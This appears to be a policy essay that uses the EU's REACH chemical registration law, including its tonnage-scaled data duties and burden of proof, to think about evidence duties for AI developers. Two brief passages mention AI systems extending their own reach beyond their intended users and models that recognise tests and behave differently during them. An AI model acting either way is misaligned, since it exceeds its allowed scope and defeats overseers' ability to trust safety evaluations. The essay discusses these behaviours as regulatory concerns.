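# Scaling AI developers' evidence duties with deployment: lessons from the EU's chemical registration law

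## What REACH is and how it came to be compared with AI rules

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. Its formal name is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), and it came into force in June 2007. A company must supply safety data on a chemical before making or importing a tonne or more of it per year, and larger volumes require more data. This is an evidence duty, meaning a legal duty to generate safety evidence and submit it to an authority. Some researchers who study AI regulation want AI developers to have an evidence duty too, and a few of them have looked to chemicals for a precedent.

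### The problem before REACH

Before REACH, EU law divided chemicals into "existing" substances, which companies had declared to be on the market in September 1981, and "new" substances, which came later. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that first proposed REACH, counted 100,106 existing substances and about 2,700 new ones. A company had to test a new substance before selling more than 10 kilograms of it, with deeper tests for long-term effects at higher volumes. The same requirements did not apply to existing substances, which made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market.

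The law therefore required the least evidence about the chemicals people encountered most often. It also favoured old chemicals over new ones, because a firm with a safer replacement had to pay for testing that the maker of the older chemical had never paid for. The Commission conceded that these burdens had held back innovation, including the development of safer chemicals.

Public authorities were responsible for finding the dangers of existing substances. They had selected about 140 priority substances for full risk assessment, out of an estimated 30,000 that companies sold in volumes above one tonne. To order a company to run tests, officials had to prove that the substance might present a serious risk and go through a lengthy committee procedure. The Commission observed that such proof was "almost impossible" without test results. Industrial users of chemicals, unlike makers and importers,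 had no duty to supply information, so the authorities also knew little about where a substance went after its first sale.

Lawsuits did not fill the gap, because an injured person generally had to prove that a particular substance had caused the injury. That is very hard when the harm appears years later and nobody has tested the substance. The white paper cites asbestos, benzene and the insecticide DDT as cases in which controls came only after the damage, because nobody had the relevant knowledge until the chemicals were already in use in large quantities.

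### The four parts of the law

The Commission's answer was a single system for old and new substances, in which companies would produce the data. By the count in *REACH: Toward the Safer Management of Chemicals* (2009), the finished law replaced 40 earlier pieces of legislation. Its four parts are these:

- Registration: manufacturers and importers of a tonne or more per year gather or generate data on their substance, assess its risks, and submit the results in a file called a dossier.
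- Evaluation: authorities check whether dossiers meet the legal requirements, examine substances that may pose a risk, and can demand further data.
- Authorisation: for listed substances of very high concern, a company needs the Commission's permission for each use, which it can get by showing that the risks are under adequate control or that the benefits justify the use and no suitable alternative exists.
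- Restriction: the EU can limit or ban the manufacture, sale or use of a substance whose risks need action.

Registration has by far the broadest scope, though food, medicines, waste and some other categories are wholly or partly exempt. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", prohibits anyone from manufacturing a substance in the EU or placing it on the market there without the required registration. Because it covers manufacture as well as sale, the rule has some bearing on AI models that never leave the company that built them.

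ECHA issues a registration number once it has confirmed that a dossier contains every required element, according to its *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), a short official guide for companies. The number does not mean that the agency has found the substance safe. Industry remains responsible for safe use, and regulators limit themselves to spot checks and especially problematic areas. Some scholars doubt that even the "no data, no market" rule holds in practice. *No data, no market… really?*, a study of how the law operates, argues that regulators have less information and fewer resources than the companies they oversee, and that the two sides systematically compromise at the expense of the rule.

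The law created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), based in Helsinki, as an independent central body to manage the system's technical, scientific and administrative work. ECHA receives the dossiers, checks them and keeps the database. According to the Council of the EU, the agency includes a committee of member states, separate committees for risk assessment and socio-economic analysis, a forum where national enforcers exchange information, and a board of appeal.

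A new substance had to have a registration before anyone made or imported it. For the thousands already in commerce that was impossible, so the law gave companies that pre-registered them, at first by December 2008, three later deadlines:

| Deadline | Existing substances due for registration |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more per year; 100 tonnes or more if very toxic to aquatic life; one tonne or more if known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm |
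| May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes per year |
| May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes per year |

Higher-volume substances had to be registered first, but the most dangerous went first whatever their tonnage. The process took eleven years from the law's entry into force, while the white paper had hoped to finish by 2012. The structure that legislators agreed in 2006 is still in place. The Commission began working on a major revision in 2020 but has now put it on hold, according to Ranger (2026) in *EU REACH regulation*.

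### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard, exposure and risk have narrower meanings in chemical regulation than in ordinary speech. Hazard is the harm a substance can do. Exposure is how much contact people or the environment have with it. Risk depends on both, so a mildly hazardous substance found in every kitchen may pose more risk than a very hazardous one in a sealed vessel.

In the safety assessment that ECHA describes, a company compares workers' estimated exposure to a substance with a limit below which toxicologists expect no harm. In an invented example, animal tests on a paint solvent show no harm at 500 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Toxicologists divide that figure by an assessment factor to allow for differences between rats and people and among people themselves. With a factor of 25, the limit is 20 milligrams, called the "derived no-effect level". The company then estimates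 how much solvent is in the air that workers breathe. Painters in a ventilated workshop, at 5 milligrams, are under the limit. Painters in a closed room, at 60, are over it, so the company must refine its estimates or add protective measures until it can show that the risk is under control. This procedure applies from 10 tonnes a year to substances whose hazard assessment gives cause for concern. Stoykova (2025), in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, reports growing scientific criticism that results from animal tests carry over poorly to humans.

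The same vocabulary can be extended to AI. If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, that ability is the hazard. Exposure is low if the model runs on an isolated machine and only five researchers can use it. If the developer then opens it to ten million customers, the hazard stays the same, but exposure is much higher, which raises the risk.

The analogy is useful but has at least two weaknesses. First, unlike a chemical, an AI system with network access and permission to act may extend its own reach to people who never chose to use it, so a count of users can understate exposure. Second, AI has no settled equivalent of the no-effect level. Nobody can identify a degree of hacking ability, or a number of users, below which harm is not expected.

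### The AI terms

A model is an architecture together with the numerical weights that training has set. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, distinguish it from an AI system, which also includes things like databases the model can search and the prompts that steer it. They do so because these additions strongly influence what the system can do. This makes it awkward to treat a model like a chemical, since a developer can change the system's capabilities without retraining the model.

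Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider it the best metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention, partly because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers commonly report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards and is usually published with the model. The system card is the closest thing in AI to a REACH dossier, though developers largely write it as they choose instead of following a legal template.

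Release means making a model available to the public or to selected customers, while internal deployment means making it available only inside the company. A model can be in internal use long before its release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that Anthropic's staff worked with successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still being trained. Some models may never be released. A company can use them internally to write code, review security or help build the next model, and Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers internal deployment.

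Under Article 9 of REACH, a company can use a substance for product and process research for five years without registering it, in quantities limited to that purpose. The company must notify ECHA of the substance's identity, its classification if it has one, the estimated quantity and the customers who will take part. ECHA can then require that only the staff of those customers handle the substance, under reasonably controlled conditions, and that none of it reaches the public. The AI Act also excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Pistillo examines closely whether this exclusion could leave internal deployment outside the Act.

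### Who has compared the two fields

The earliest attempt to apply the chemicals model to AI appears to be a blog post, Dodds (2020), *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* Leigh Dodds called it a thought experiment and said it was not based on detailed research. Dodds suggested that for certain well-defined applications, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, companies should register their systems with a standard set of documents, test them under agreed protocols, and demonstrate their safety to agreed standards. Dodds was more interested, however, in REACH's requirement that companies registering the same chemical share data from animal tests and divide the cost, which avoids needless repeat tests. Dodds imagined AI companies pooling training and test data in the same way, and perhaps letting others reuse their trained models after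 some years, but conceded that pooling would help only where applications have similar data needs, and that there may be few of those. The post does not discuss REACH's link between a chemical's volume and the data required.

Four years later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) devoted a paragraph of *AI Model Registries* to REACH, in a survey of registries that also covers medicines, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. They observed that REACH is broader than the registries of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and demands more extensive safety data. Their proposal is much more detailed than Dodds's. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, would register each model with the government before deployment, report details including its size, training compute and training data, and review the entry twice a year. Developers who failed to comply would be fined a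 percentage of turnover, and businesses that build on such models would have to check that they were registered.

The proposal differs from REACH, however, in how it treats missing evidence, which is the point that matters most here. McKernon and colleagues want a minimal registry that mostly collects information developers already have, with no licensing and no mandatory standards. A developer would submit the results of any evaluations it had conducted, so one that had conducted none would have little to report about them. Under REACH, the registrant (the company that registers the substance) must generate missing data or justify the gap. The proposed registry also has a single threshold for entry, whereas REACH's requirements increase in steps with tonnage.

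Other writers have drawn on regimes similar to REACH. Stix and colleagues looked for lessons on internal deployment in the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for new chemical substances. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) takes the FDA's oversight of medical devices as its model and works through the comparison at length. Much AI scholarship has also arrived at the idea of developer-supplied evidence without drawing on chemical regulation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists several such proposals and identifies their common premise that providers know more about their models than regulators do and should therefore bear the risk of demonstrating compliance.

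No fuller proposal for a REACH-style AI law has come to light, and nobody seems to have worked through the part of REACH that ties the amount of evidence to the scale of production. The European Parliament and Council justified that tie in the law's preamble on the grounds that volume gives "an indication of the potential for exposure". AI has no obvious equivalent of the tonne. Training compute is known early, but it is a rough guide to hazard more than to exposure. User numbers and revenue track exposure better, but they are at or near zero for a model deployed only internally. Autonomy, meaning how much a system does and for how long without a person approving its steps, bears on both hazard and exposure but is the hardest of these to measure. Should the evidence that AI developers owe rise with scale, as it does for chemical companies, and if so, which measure of scale should be used?

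## What the producer has to prove

REACH has a reputation for reversing the burden of proof. The 2009 overview *REACH* calls this the law's most distinctive and innovative feature, because public authorities no longer have to prove that a substance is risky. That is right about some parts of the law and wrong about others, since "burden of proof" runs together three separate matters:

- The evidence duty: who has to generate safety data and submit it?
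- The duty to persuade: does the producer have to convince an authority that the product is acceptable before selling it?
- The risk of doubt: who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?

In an invented example, a company exposes 50 rats to a new solvent and five develop tumours, compared with two in an unexposed group of the same size. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the company has only an evidence duty, it can report the result and start selling. If it also has a duty to persuade, it has to wait until an authority accepts its explanation. If a second study is equally inconclusive, whether the solvent can be sold depends on who carries the risk of doubt.

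### Registration and authorisation

Registration under REACH imposes the full evidence duty once a company reaches the tonnage threshold, even if no official suspects the substance. Applegate (2008), in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH*, a legal comparison of the European and American systems, explains that whoever needs to change the status quo has a reason to look for information. The company has that reason if its product must stay off the market until it supplies the data. If the product can stay on the market until a regulator proves harm, the company does better with what Applegate calls "secrecy or ignorance".

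Article 1 makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm, but they don't have to persuade anyone of this to register them. ECHA normally has three weeks to check that a dossier is complete, and under Article 20 (*Common provisions for all registrations*, 2018) that check doesn't assess the "quality or the adequacy" of the data. According to ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021), a company can begin manufacturing as soon as it has its registration number. The maker of the solvent with the ambiguous rat study would get a number on the same terms as a competitor with clean results.

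Once a substance is registered, the authorities bear most of the risk of doubt. To restrict it, they need a dossier that "demonstrates" that action across the EU is necessary, and two expert committees must give opinions on the dossier. Applegate reads this as a return to the older burden of proof, with a procedure that is in some ways about as complex as the American one.

Authorisation comes much closer to a duty to persuade, since a company must make its case to the Commission before it can use or sell a listed substance. A dispute over two lead-based pigments settled who bears the risk when the evidence leaves doubt. In 2013 DCC Maastricht applied to sell the pigments, which are carcinogenic and toxic to reproduction, for six uses, including yellow road markings. Two member states and Norway pointed out that nobody there used them in road paint, and one of those member states had banned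 that use 20 years earlier. The Commission still approved the application in 2016. It limited the permission to cases where no other substance would perform as well, and told users to submit information about alternatives afterwards.

Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the approval in 2019. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) quotes the central holding that if uncertainties remain about whether alternatives exist, the applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof" and cannot have the authorisation. The Commission appealed, arguing that this standard was impossible to meet because every scientific assessment contains some uncertainty. In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that nobody had to establish the absence of alternatives with absolute certainty, but it agreed with the General Court that the applicant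 has to show that no suitable alternative is available.

ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argues that the Commission and other main actors "mostly ignored" this reversal of the burden until the courts stepped in. The group campaigns for stricter chemical controls and is a partisan source, but the pigment decision fits its description because the Commission granted permission first and asked for the missing evidence later. An AI law that put the risk of doubt on developers could fail in the same way if the regulator were reluctant to refuse permission.

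### The American circle

The United States took a different route in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. Its preamble made manufacturers responsible for developing safety data, but the operative sections left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that it needed the data. For existing chemicals this produced a circle:

1. The EPA suspects that a chemical is harmful and wants the manufacturer to test it.
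2. Before ordering a test, the agency has to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or at least that exposure is extensive. The finding has to survive demanding review in court.
3. To support a finding of risk, the agency needs toxicity data, which for most chemicals it doesn't have.
4. The test that would supply the data is the one the agency cannot yet order.

European law before REACH had much the same flaw. Under US law, by Applegate's account, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of about 62,000 existing chemicals after three decades. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the failure, because most of the 62,000 were of little regulatory interest. But a 1998 EPA study covered only chemicals made in high volumes, where one would expect the most research, and found no public basic toxicity information for 43% of them and a full basic set for just 7%. In *Better Safe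 Than Sorry*, Liebler describes the law as giving chemicals a "presumption of innocence".

Applegate points to a National Academy of Sciences study that found gaps in the data for every category of chemical, but much smaller ones for food, drugs and pesticides, where applicants had to demonstrate safety to get a licence. This suggests that the burden of proof affects how much testing is done, but the categories also differ in other ways. People swallow medicines, and pesticides are designed to kill living things, so both would probably be tested more than a floor varnish under any law.

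The rules for new chemicals were little stricter. A manufacturer had to notify the EPA before starting production and pass on whatever safety information it had, but did not have to generate any new information. The EPA acknowledged that many notices contained little or no toxicity data. If the agency did not act within the review period, production could begin.

Congress rewrote much of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA can now order tests when it needs the results to evaluate a chemical's risks or review a new chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must explain why it needs the results, which is far easier than making that finding. The agency must also reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, and if it has too little information to judge, it must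 prohibit or limit the chemical in the meantime. When evidence about a new chemical is lacking, the company therefore now bears more of the consequences under American law than under REACH registration.

The reform still did not require a minimum set of data for every chemical on the market. The EPA decides what to request, chemical by chemical, and it still has to show an unreasonable risk before it can restrict an existing chemical. Under REACH, the evidence duty starts automatically at a tonne a year. The most useful lesson for AI in this comparison seems to be that the trigger should be something an authority can observe without already knowing whether the product is dangerous. If a regulator could demand evaluations only of models it had shown to be hazardous, it would be in the EPA's position before the reform.

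### What current AI laws require

The EU's AI Act is essentially a product-safety law for AI systems with particular uses. Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that its rules on general-purpose models, which can serve many different purposes, were added later in the drafting and depart from that framework. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that these rules require developers to document a model's design, testing and limitations, and to supply information to companies that build products on it. Developers must give the technical documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, only on request. The Act does not prescribe a list of safety tests for ordinary general-purpose models. Developers must do more for models with "systemic risk", a category that depends largely on training compute. They must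 evaluate these models, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved in August 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer of a systemic-risk model that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code sets out two documents that resemble parts of a REACH dossier. The Model Documentation Form records basic facts such as a model's architecture, size, training data, training compute and intended uses. The Safety and Security Model Report, which only systemic-risk models need, is much closer to a safety assessment. In it, the developer must describe its evaluations and their results, supply random samples of the model's outputs from those evaluations,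 explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office by the time of release, or shortly afterwards in some cases, and does not have to wait for a reply. This makes the process more like registration than authorisation. It is looser than both in one respect, because developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a chemical company must compare exposure with a limit it has derived by a prescribed method.

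California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and relies on public disclosure. A large developer of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, responds to them and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which a duty that began at release would not cover.

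SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not specify which tests a developer must run. A company with a thin framework therefore has to produce much less evidence than one with a thorough framework. The model registry that McKernon and colleagues propose has a similar weakness.

| Regime | Evidence duty | Duty to persuade before sale | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
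|---|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | Set by law, rising with tonnage | No | Mostly the authorities |
| REACH authorisation | Set by law | Yes | The applicant |
| TSCA before 2016, existing chemicals | Only after the EPA had found possible risk or extensive exposure | No | The EPA |
| TSCA since 2016, new chemicals | When the EPA requests data | In effect, since the EPA must reach a decision | The company |
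| EU AI Act and Code, systemic-risk models | Set by law in outline, with most methods left to the developer | No | Mostly the authorities |
| SB 53 | Set largely by the developer's own framework | No | The state |

Such paperwork may later matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that US judges decide negligence by asking what was reasonable, which can be stricter than what was customary. In their example, a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat in breach of its duty for having no working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A published AI safety standard could similarly put a developer who ignored it at a disadvantage in court, even if the standard were voluntary. This gives companies a reason to test and keep records, but it does less for injured people, who usually still have to prove that the system caused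 the harm.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long used them, and Kierans and colleagues cite several recent attempts to adapt them to AI. In a safety case, the developer has to spell out the reasoning, which exposes any steps that lack evidence, whereas a test report lists results and leaves the reader to interpret them.

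Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model would give amateurs no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It might rest this on four smaller claims:

- The model fails at the hardest steps of the process.
- The tests cover all the steps that matter.
- The testers tried as hard as a determined amateur would.
- Nobody will be able to improve the model much after release.

Test scores support the first claim directly. The second needs the judgement of biologists, and the third needs records of how the testers worked. The fourth may be false if the developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then train it further. A critic can attack any of these claims, and the main claim fails if any of them fails.

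A safety case is a format for presenting evidence, and its legal force depends on whether a regulator has to accept it. If a developer needs that acceptance before going ahead, it has a duty to persuade, and it cannot proceed while the regulator remains in doubt. If the developer only has to file the document, it still has just an evidence duty, though the evidence is better organised. The Code's Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable, is close to this second kind of safety case.

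The danger is that a company that wants to release a product will write a persuasive argument for releasing it. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formally correct procedures. A safety case makes omissions easier to spot, but only for a reader with the expertise and the incentive to look for them.

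### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

The main objection to this approach is that AI models are poorly suited to proof of safety. A chemical has fixed properties that laboratories can measure with standard methods, but what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, what tools they connect to it and whether anyone has trained it further. A hypothetical model might solve 20 of 100 hacking exercises with a plain prompt, 50 with software tools and repeated attempts, and 70 after fine-tuning on security work, and none of these would be the true figure. A success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may only show that the testers did not find the way to bring it out.

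The objection is partly right, but it overstates the certainty of chemical regulation. Results in rats may not apply to people, and toxicologists cannot identify a safe level for some substances, including some carcinogens. REACH already deals with substances that nobody can prove safe. Article 60 lets applicants for authorisation prove the benefits and the lack of alternatives instead of safety.

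The difference in what happens after sale is harder to dismiss. In an example from ECHA, a company that buys registered substances and mixes them into paint does not have to register them again. This makes sense because each substance in the paint is still the one that somebody tested. But fine-tuning a model or giving it new tools may add abilities that the original developer never tested. Teichmann notes that the AI Act leaves it unclear how much a business must modify a model to become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties.

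A workable alternative to requiring proof is to oblige developers to run stated tests under stated conditions and report the results, which is roughly what REACH registration does. For AI, the conditions would have to include the exact version of the model, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, and whether the testers had removed the safeguards. The Code already goes some way towards this. Under it, evaluators should draw out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools, extra computing time and fine-tuning, at a level that matches what realistic misusers could manage. A developer can comply with a duty to test and report, and an inspector can establish whether it did, but neither is possible with a duty to prove that a model is safe.

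However, somebody has to write the tests, and if the technical standards are weak or late, the evidence duty will be too. Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior of technical standards, and they see threats to both substance and legitimacy in that design.

Even with good standards, a duty to test and report would miss any danger that nobody had thought to test for, and a good result could go out of date as soon as a customer connected the model to something new. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Repeating the tests after major changes would help with customers' additions, provided the law made clear who had to do it.

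The duty also leaves open what should happen after a bad result. A developer could run every required test, report that its model can plan an attack on a power grid, and release the model the next day without breaching the duty. REACH has the same gap at registration and relies on authorisation and restriction to close it. The great majority of chemicals are not on the authorisation list, so the authorities have to make the case for restricting them.

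## How REACH raises data demands with tonnage

REACH has four tonnage bands, starting at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Article 12 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* ties each band to an annex that lists endpoints, the properties that tests must measure. The annexes run from VII to X and are cumulative, so a company at 500 tonnes must provide the data in Annexes VII, VIII and IX. These lists are minimums, and every registrant must also submit any other relevant information it has.

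### The four bands

| Yearly volume per registrant | Annex added | Typical new studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | VII | Melting point, flammability and solubility; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; poisoning from a single swallowed dose; short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae; biodegradability |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | VIII | Genetic damage in mammalian cells; 28 days of repeated doses in rats; a screening test for harm to reproduction; short-term toxicity to fish |
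| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | IX | 90 days of repeated doses; harm to unborn young; long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas; build-up in fish; short-term effects on soil organisms |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | X | Reproduction and the health of offspring; harm to unborn young in a second species; long-term effects on soil and sediment organisms; in some cases, cancer |

The lowest band covers what a person needs to know to store and handle a substance, plus the harms that appear quickly. Some of these requirements have exceptions. In ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017), a worked example for small registrants, a company skips the boiling point because its substance is a solid that melts at 350°C. It also skips the tests for eye irritation, skin allergy and toxicity when swallowed, because it already knows that the substance burns skin.

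At 10 tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety report, which documents the safety assessment described earlier. A company below 10 tonnes reports hazards and gives advice on safe use, but it doesn't have to work out whether anyone's exposure is too high.

Each higher tonnage band adds new kinds of study rather than larger versions of earlier ones. At 10 tonnes, the standard fish test exposes fish to the substance for 96 hours and counts the deaths. The long-term test at 100 tonnes starts with eggs and follows the young fish as they grow, at concentrations that may be too low to kill an adult. A bigger 96-hour test would give a more precise figure for the lethal concentration, but it would not show whether a much lower concentration stunts growth. If AI law copied this feature, a developer that moved up a tier would have to provide a different type of evaluation, such as a trial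 in which novices attempt a dangerous task with the model's help, rather than a longer list of exam questions.

The drawback of this design is that slow harms get the least attention at low volumes. A company can sell 90 tonnes of a substance every year for decades without doing a 90-day study, unless earlier results justify one.

### Testing proposals

Before running a test listed in Annex IX or X, the registrant must submit a testing proposal and wait for ECHA's decision. This requirement exists mainly for animal welfare, since these studies use many animals and REACH permits tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. If a proposal involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes it and gives anyone with relevant data 45 days to submit it. The agency then drafts a decision that accepts the proposal, changes it, adds further tests or rejects it. The registrant can comment and the member states can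 propose amendments before the decision becomes final.

ECHA has to examine every testing proposal, but it checks the quality of other data only in selected dossiers. It reviews the proposals before anyone has spent money or used animals on a badly designed study. AI developers and regulators might benefit from the same arrangement for expensive evaluations, since a design flaw is much cheaper to fix before the work starts.

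The arrangement also delays the evidence, because a company that reaches 100 tonnes can complete its dossier with a plan for the long-term tests and continue selling while ECHA considers the plan and a laboratory carries it out. In the top two bands, the "no data, no market" rule is therefore closer to requiring a plan for these tests than requiring their results.

### One substance at 8, 120 and 1,500 tonnes

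Suppose a firm invents an additive that stops paint from thickening in the tin.

The firm expects to make **8 tonnes** in its first year. Because the additive is new, the firm must submit the full Annex VII data set before it starts production. The tests show mild skin irritation, no mutations in bacteria, and slow breakdown in water. The firm submits these results with advice on safe use and receives a registration number. It does not have to submit a chemical safety report.

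Three years later, a large paint maker adopts the additive and the firm's output rises to 120 tonnes. The firm has passed two thresholds, so it must now supply the information required by both Annex VIII and Annex IX. Under Article 12, it has to tell ECHA immediately what additional information it needs, so that the agency can point it to tests other companies have already done. The updated dossier is due within three months, or six if it includes a testing proposal, according to the *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1)* (2025) from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association.

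The firm commissions the tests on mammalian cells, the reproductive screening test and the short-term fish test, and writes its first chemical safety report. It also proposes long-term tests on fish and water fleas, a study of unborn young, and a 90-day rat study, which under Annex IX lets it leave out the 28-day one. Two years later, the 90-day study shows liver damage at doses that had caused no visible harm when swallowed once. The firm lowers its no-effect level, and painters who use the product indoors now need better ventilation.

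**1,500 tonnes.** In its eighth year the firm passes 1,000 tonnes and proposes the Annex X studies, including one in which a laboratory doses rats before they mate and follows their offspring into adulthood. ECHA takes months to decide on the proposal, and the study takes longer. By the time the results arrive, the additive has been on the market for about ten years and people have used several thousand tonnes of it.

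The additive caused liver damage from the first tonne, but nobody looked for it until sales had grown fifteenfold. This delay is deliberate. If the firm had owed every study at 8 tonnes, it might never have launched the product, and most substances that start at low volumes stay there. Delaying studies is reasonable if harm grows roughly in step with volume, but it works badly if a few tonnes can do serious damage or if volume grows faster than laboratories can complete the studies.

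### Why the law counts tonnes

Tonnage is easy to measure because companies already record what they make, buy and sell, and inspectors can compare those records with invoices and customs declarations. Cefic advises companies to track their volumes automatically and to check at least once a year which band they are in. A company can also roughly estimate its volume before it starts production, when nobody has any test results, so using tonnage avoids the circular problem in the American system described earlier.

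Tonnage is less closely tied to exposure. More tonnes usually mean more workers handling the substance, more products containing it and more of it escaping into rivers. But 2,000 tonnes of a chemical that one factory makes and consumes in sealed pipes may reach nobody, while 5 tonnes of a solvent in hobby glue may reach 100,000 homes. REACH corrects for the first case by requiring much less data on intermediates, which are substances that a plant converts into others, if the company keeps them under strict control. It treats the hobby glue differently, as described below.

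Tonnage doesn't indicate how hazardous a substance is. A company doesn't have to register an extremely toxic substance if it makes only 900 kilograms a year, but one that makes 1,500 tonnes a year of a fairly harmless substance must submit proposals for the most demanding studies on the list, unless it can justify leaving them out.

### Gaps in the count

REACH counts tonnes per registrant and never adds them up across the market. If ten companies each make 9 tonnes of the same substance, people and the environment are exposed to 90 tonnes, but every company is in the lowest band and none has to provide a 28-day study or a chemical safety report. One company making all 90 tonnes would have to provide both. Companies that register the same substance must share data, so one large producer is enough to get the studies for higher tonnages done, but what each company has to provide still depends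 on its own tonnage band. ECHA told registrants this in one *Decision on a compliance check*, which demanded long-term tests on fish and invertebrates by August 2026 from those subject to Annex IX.

REACH also counts tonnage separately for each legal entity, even for sister companies. A corporate group could in principle split its production between subsidiaries to keep each one under a threshold. AI companies could do something similar if a law counted users per subsidiary or per product name.

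Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics and many coatings, are exempt from registration. Regulators have generally considered them less dangerous than other chemicals because most are too large to pass into living cells. The manufacturer or importer must instead register the polymer's smaller building blocks, or monomers, if the polymer contains enough of them and nobody further up the supply chain has done so. In case A-001-2020 before the ECHA Board of Appeal, for example, a company that imported polymers had registered one of their monomers, cyanoguanidine, at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Data on a monomer may be a poor guide to the finished polymer, which can behave quite differently.

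### The corrections built into the law

Annex III decides which low-volume substances need health and environmental tests. It applies to existing substances between 1 and 10 tonnes, while new ones always owe the whole of Annex VII. An existing substance owes the whole set in either of these cases:

- It is likely to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or to persist in the environment and build up in living things.
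- It is likely to be hazardous in any way that would need a warning label, and it has widespread uses, for instance in consumer products.

A suspected severe hazard is enough by itself to require the full data, while a milder one counts only if many people may come into contact with the substance. If neither condition applies, the company supplies only the physical and chemical data, plus anything else it already has. These conditions are a more sensible trigger than tonnage alone, and an AI law could use similar ones. A small developer might have to provide a full set of evaluations if its model seemed likely to have a very dangerous ability, or if the model had a less dangerous one and many users.

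A weakness of Annex III, however, is that a substance can lack indications of effects either because it is harmless or because nobody has looked. In an example from ECHA, a company whose pigment goes into the coating of a consumer article has no environmental data and need not obtain any, "since there are no indications of effects". This is the American circle on a smaller scale. ECHA reduces the problem by publishing an inventory of substances that probably meet the criteria, and it expects companies to consult databases and computer predictions based on chemical structure. A company can depart from the inventory if it has data showing that the suspicion is wrong, but it must keep a record of its reasoning for inspectors. The relief for existing substances also preserves a little of their old advantage, which REACH was supposed to remove.

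A positive result in the bacterial mutation test can also oblige a company to do further studies that its tonnage would not otherwise require. A 2022 Commission regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, amended the annexes partly to clarify what follows from such a result. The law limits ECHA's use of these triggers, though. Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal Upholds Appeal*, a consultancy's account of a May 2026 ruling, describes how the agency asked the chemical company LANXESS to test whether a phosphate compound harms the developing nervous system. The Board of Appeal held that ECHA could request additional information under Annex VIII, but that the provision it had cited gave it no legal basis for requiring this kind.

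The legislators who passed REACH knew that its rules for the lowest tonnages were a compromise. Article 138 required the Commission to review whether companies below 10 tonnes should also prepare chemical safety reports, and whether the data requirements for the 1 to 10 tonne band should change. It also lets the Commission propose registration for some polymers once there is a practical and affordable way to select them. The Commission planned to cover both polymers and low-volume substances in its revision of REACH, but that revision is on hold and the main gaps remain. Because Article 138 required a review but left any change to a later proposal, delay left the existing rules in place. An AI law with a provisional threshold would run the same risk unless it specified what would happen if nobody acted on the review.

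### Companies that lowered their band

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it, and under REACH that reason is strongest when ECHA has just asked for expensive studies. ECHA's Board of Appeal, which hears challenges to the agency's decisions, has ruled several times on registrants who moved down a tonnage band right after such a request.

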